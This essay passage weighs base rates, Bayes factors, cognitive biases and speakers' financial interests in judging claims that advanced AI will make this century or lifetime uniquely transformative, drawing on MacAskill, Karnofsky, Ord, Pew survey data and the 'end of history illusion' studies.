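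A gap of more than a thousand lifetimes would be too narrow to see on Karnofsky's chart. If the technology were equally likely to arrive in any of the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that it arrives in this one would be 0.1%. So a reader could accept his whole comparison and still expect the child born in 2021 to live through an ordinary century.

An unusual situation makes an unusual event more likely only if the two are connected. Fast economic growth is connected to new inventions, so it is some reason to expect more of them. It is hard to see why an empty galaxy would make advanced AI more likely by 2100.

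Commenters on *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* raised other problems. One pointed out that a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so distant settlements would diverge and compete. The outcome might then depend little on the values of the first settlers, which would make our century less decisive. Another asked why change should ever settle down, since there may always be another frontier. If so, an AI revolution could be one of several of similar size, and the most important might come long after everyone now alive has died.

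Karnofsky argues that present growth can't last. MacAskill calls this the best argument against his own position, because critical inventions are more likely to appear when inventions come quickly. But he thinks the argument could apply equally to some other century in the next few thousand years.

### Why the lifetime claim starts from better odds

The claim that AI will be the largest change in a lifetime doesn't require a comparison with the next billion years. MacAskill also defines a period's influence by how much good one person can do in it, not by how much changes. He notes that the 20th century may have been a bigger deal than the 17th even if one person could do more good in the 17th, when only a fifth as many people were alive. He can therefore doubt that ours is the most influential time ever and still forecast, with Moorhouse, a century of technological progress in a decade.

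Low starting odds are hardly a problem for the personal claim, which compares AI only with other events in the same life. Every life has some largest change. If AI were one of ten equally likely candidates for that change, alongside events such as a war or a pandemic, it would start at 10%, and a Bayes factor of 9 would raise that to 50%. Ten is an arbitrary number, but no sensible list of candidates would bring the starting probability anywhere near 1 in 100 million.

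The claim that people alive today will see more change than anyone before them is harder to satisfy. About 125 lifetimes of 80 years fit into the 10,000 years since farming began. If the amount of change varied from one lifetime to the next without any trend, each lifetime would be equally likely to contain the most change, so the latest would have a 1 in 125 chance.

| Claim | Starting probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
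|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| This is the most influential of 100,000 centuries (MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| The same as the first row, but for people now alive or still to come, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last (Mogensen) | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 |
| The latest of 125 lifetimes contains the most change | 1 in 125 | 14 |
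| A decisive event happens this century (Ord) | 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 | 2 to 4 |

Even 1 in 125 is too low, because income growth per lifetime has been rising. In DeLong's series, average world income rose about 2.3-fold between 1800 and 1875, 3.7-fold between 1850 and 1925, 5.5-fold between 1900 and 1975, and 5.9-fold between 1925 and 2000. People who turned 75 in 1875, 1925, 1975 and 2000 had each seen incomes rise more than in any earlier lifetime, so all four groups would have been wrong to assume in youth that their own time was ordinary.

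That run of records may be ending, since the last two figures are close together and Gordon's evidence suggests that daily life in the United States changed less after 1970 than before. A new record also wouldn't have to come from AI, because catch-up growth in Africa and South Asia could set one for average world income. Still, new records have been common enough since 1800 that nobody can dismiss the next one on principle.

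Transitions as large as those to farming or industry are rarer. Coefficient Giving's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* notes two in about 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300, and concludes that dismissing the possibility of another would be a mistake. If such transitions began at random at a rate of two per 10,000 years, the chance of one beginning within an 80-year life would be 1.6%. At one per 300 years, it would be 23%. As in the dispute between MacAskill and Ord, the estimate depends mostly on how far back one starts counting.

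Karnofsky prefers to use the recent past as a guide and argues that this century is already unusual enough to lower the burden of proof. In *The most important century sequence introduction*, he puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Raising a probability from 23% to two thirds takes a Bayes factor of about 7. Evidence about AI itself could plausibly provide that, but hardly a factor of 11 million.

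### Overrating the present and underrating the future

People can be biased towards seeing their own time as exceptional even when the starting odds are better. MacAskill argues that we easily see the importance of current events, take past changes for granted and can't picture future ones. His example is Li Si, who in the third century BC urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". This is an odd example, because Qin did unify China in 221 BC, so Li Si had a better case than most for calling his time exceptional.

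In the summer of 2016, the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults to name the ten historic events of their lifetimes that had affected the country most. The overall top ten included a mass shooting at an Orlando nightclub that had happened only days before the survey began. It was a terrible event, but few people would have expected it to rank beside the Vietnam War for long.

In the same survey, 76% named the attacks of 11 September 2001 and only 22% named the technology revolution. The question was about events, so it favoured things that happen on a single day. But the result also suggests that if AI spreads gradually, many people may not think of it when asked what changed most in their lives, even if it altered more of their daily routine than any attack or election.

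Other research suggests that people underestimate future change, at least in themselves. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published six studies of more than 19,000 people and named the result the "end of history illusion". In the first, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 described their present personality and were randomly assigned to describe either their personality ten years earlier or the one they expected to have in ten years. The psychologists compared each age group's forecasts with the memories of people ten years older, such as 30-year-olds' forecasts with 40-year-olds' memories. At every age, the older group remembered more change than the younger group expected.

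Faulty memories could have produced this gap. To check, the psychologists looked at a separate study in which more than 3,800 Americans were tested twice, about ten years apart. The measured change was close to what people remembered and larger than what they predicted. In another study, the psychologists asked 170 people to price a concert ticket. Some offered an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while the others offered an average of $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago within the next week.

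Part of the gap in the personality study may be a statistical effect. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to become much more outgoing or much less outgoing should give "no change" as her best single forecast, even though she is sure she will change. The concert study largely avoids this problem, because people who are unsure of their future tastes should offer a lower price. But both studies concern people's own personalities and tastes. Someone can expect to love the same band in 2036 and also expect robots to do the housework, so the illusion is only indirect evidence that people underestimate technology.

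In his article for Our World in Data, Roser gives three more specific reasons why people find it hard to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously.

- Past transformations took generations, so people underestimate how fast technology can now change the world.
- Most people first met intelligent machines in films, and react to the idea much as they would to vampires or zombies.
- It is hard to imagine a very different future. Any detailed scenario also needs many extra assumptions about the world around the AI, so it tends to sound contrived or silly.

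These are good reasons not to trust a feeling that the idea is absurd, but they are not evidence that it is true, because people would find a false prediction about intelligent machines just as hard to take seriously. Films, on the other hand, might make the idea seem more plausible by making a machine takeover easy to imagine.

The same person can have both biases. Someone in 2026 might overrate chatbots compared with antibiotics and still underrate how different 2066 will be. Nobody has measured which error is larger for AI. Past forecasts don't show which is larger either, since forecasters in the 1960s expected far too much of computers, while recent expert panels have expected too little of AI models.

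### What a speaker's interest shows

The people who make the largest claims about AI often profit from them. Companies such as Google and Anthropic need enormous sums to train their models, and investors will pay more for a share in a company they expect to remake the world. The claims also attract customers, job applicants and government attention.

A speaker's interest in a claim affects how much evidence their statement provides, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a chief executive would call AI the largest change of our lives with a probability of 95% if it were true and 90% if it were not. Hearing the executive say so multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose someone with nothing to sell would say the same thing with a probability of 60% if it were true and 20% if it were not. Hearing it from them multiplies the odds by 3. A listener should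 give the executive's remark almost no weight, but should not count it as evidence against the claim.

Some developers have also asked for slower progress, which is harder to explain as salesmanship. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. A slowdown would probably cost both companies revenue. But a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a leading company loses less from a slowdown if its rivals have to slow down too. The appeals are some evidence that these executives believe what they say about AI, but weaker evidence that they are right.

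People without an AI company to promote have made similar claims about the present. Derek Parfit called it the hinge of history years before ChatGPT existed. Superforecasters on a monthly panel saw a real chance that by 2040 AI would change the world as much as farming did. Even Arvind Narayanan, a skeptic of many claims about AI, thinks it may matter as much as electricity.

But it can be hard to say who has no stake. Karnofsky has disclosed that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and he later joined the company. Interests can also be non-financial. MacAskill admits that people like him, who want stronger action against extinction risks, may unconsciously overstate those risks. Sceptics also have books and reputations to protect. Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the committee behind the 1964 warning about automation didn't sell computers and was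 still wrong.

A speaker's motives matter less when others can check the claim. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, gave outside support to the company's claim that AI speeds up its research, although METR relied on Anthropic's data. Nobody can check a claim about 2066 this way, so the speaker's reasons deserve more attention than their confidence.
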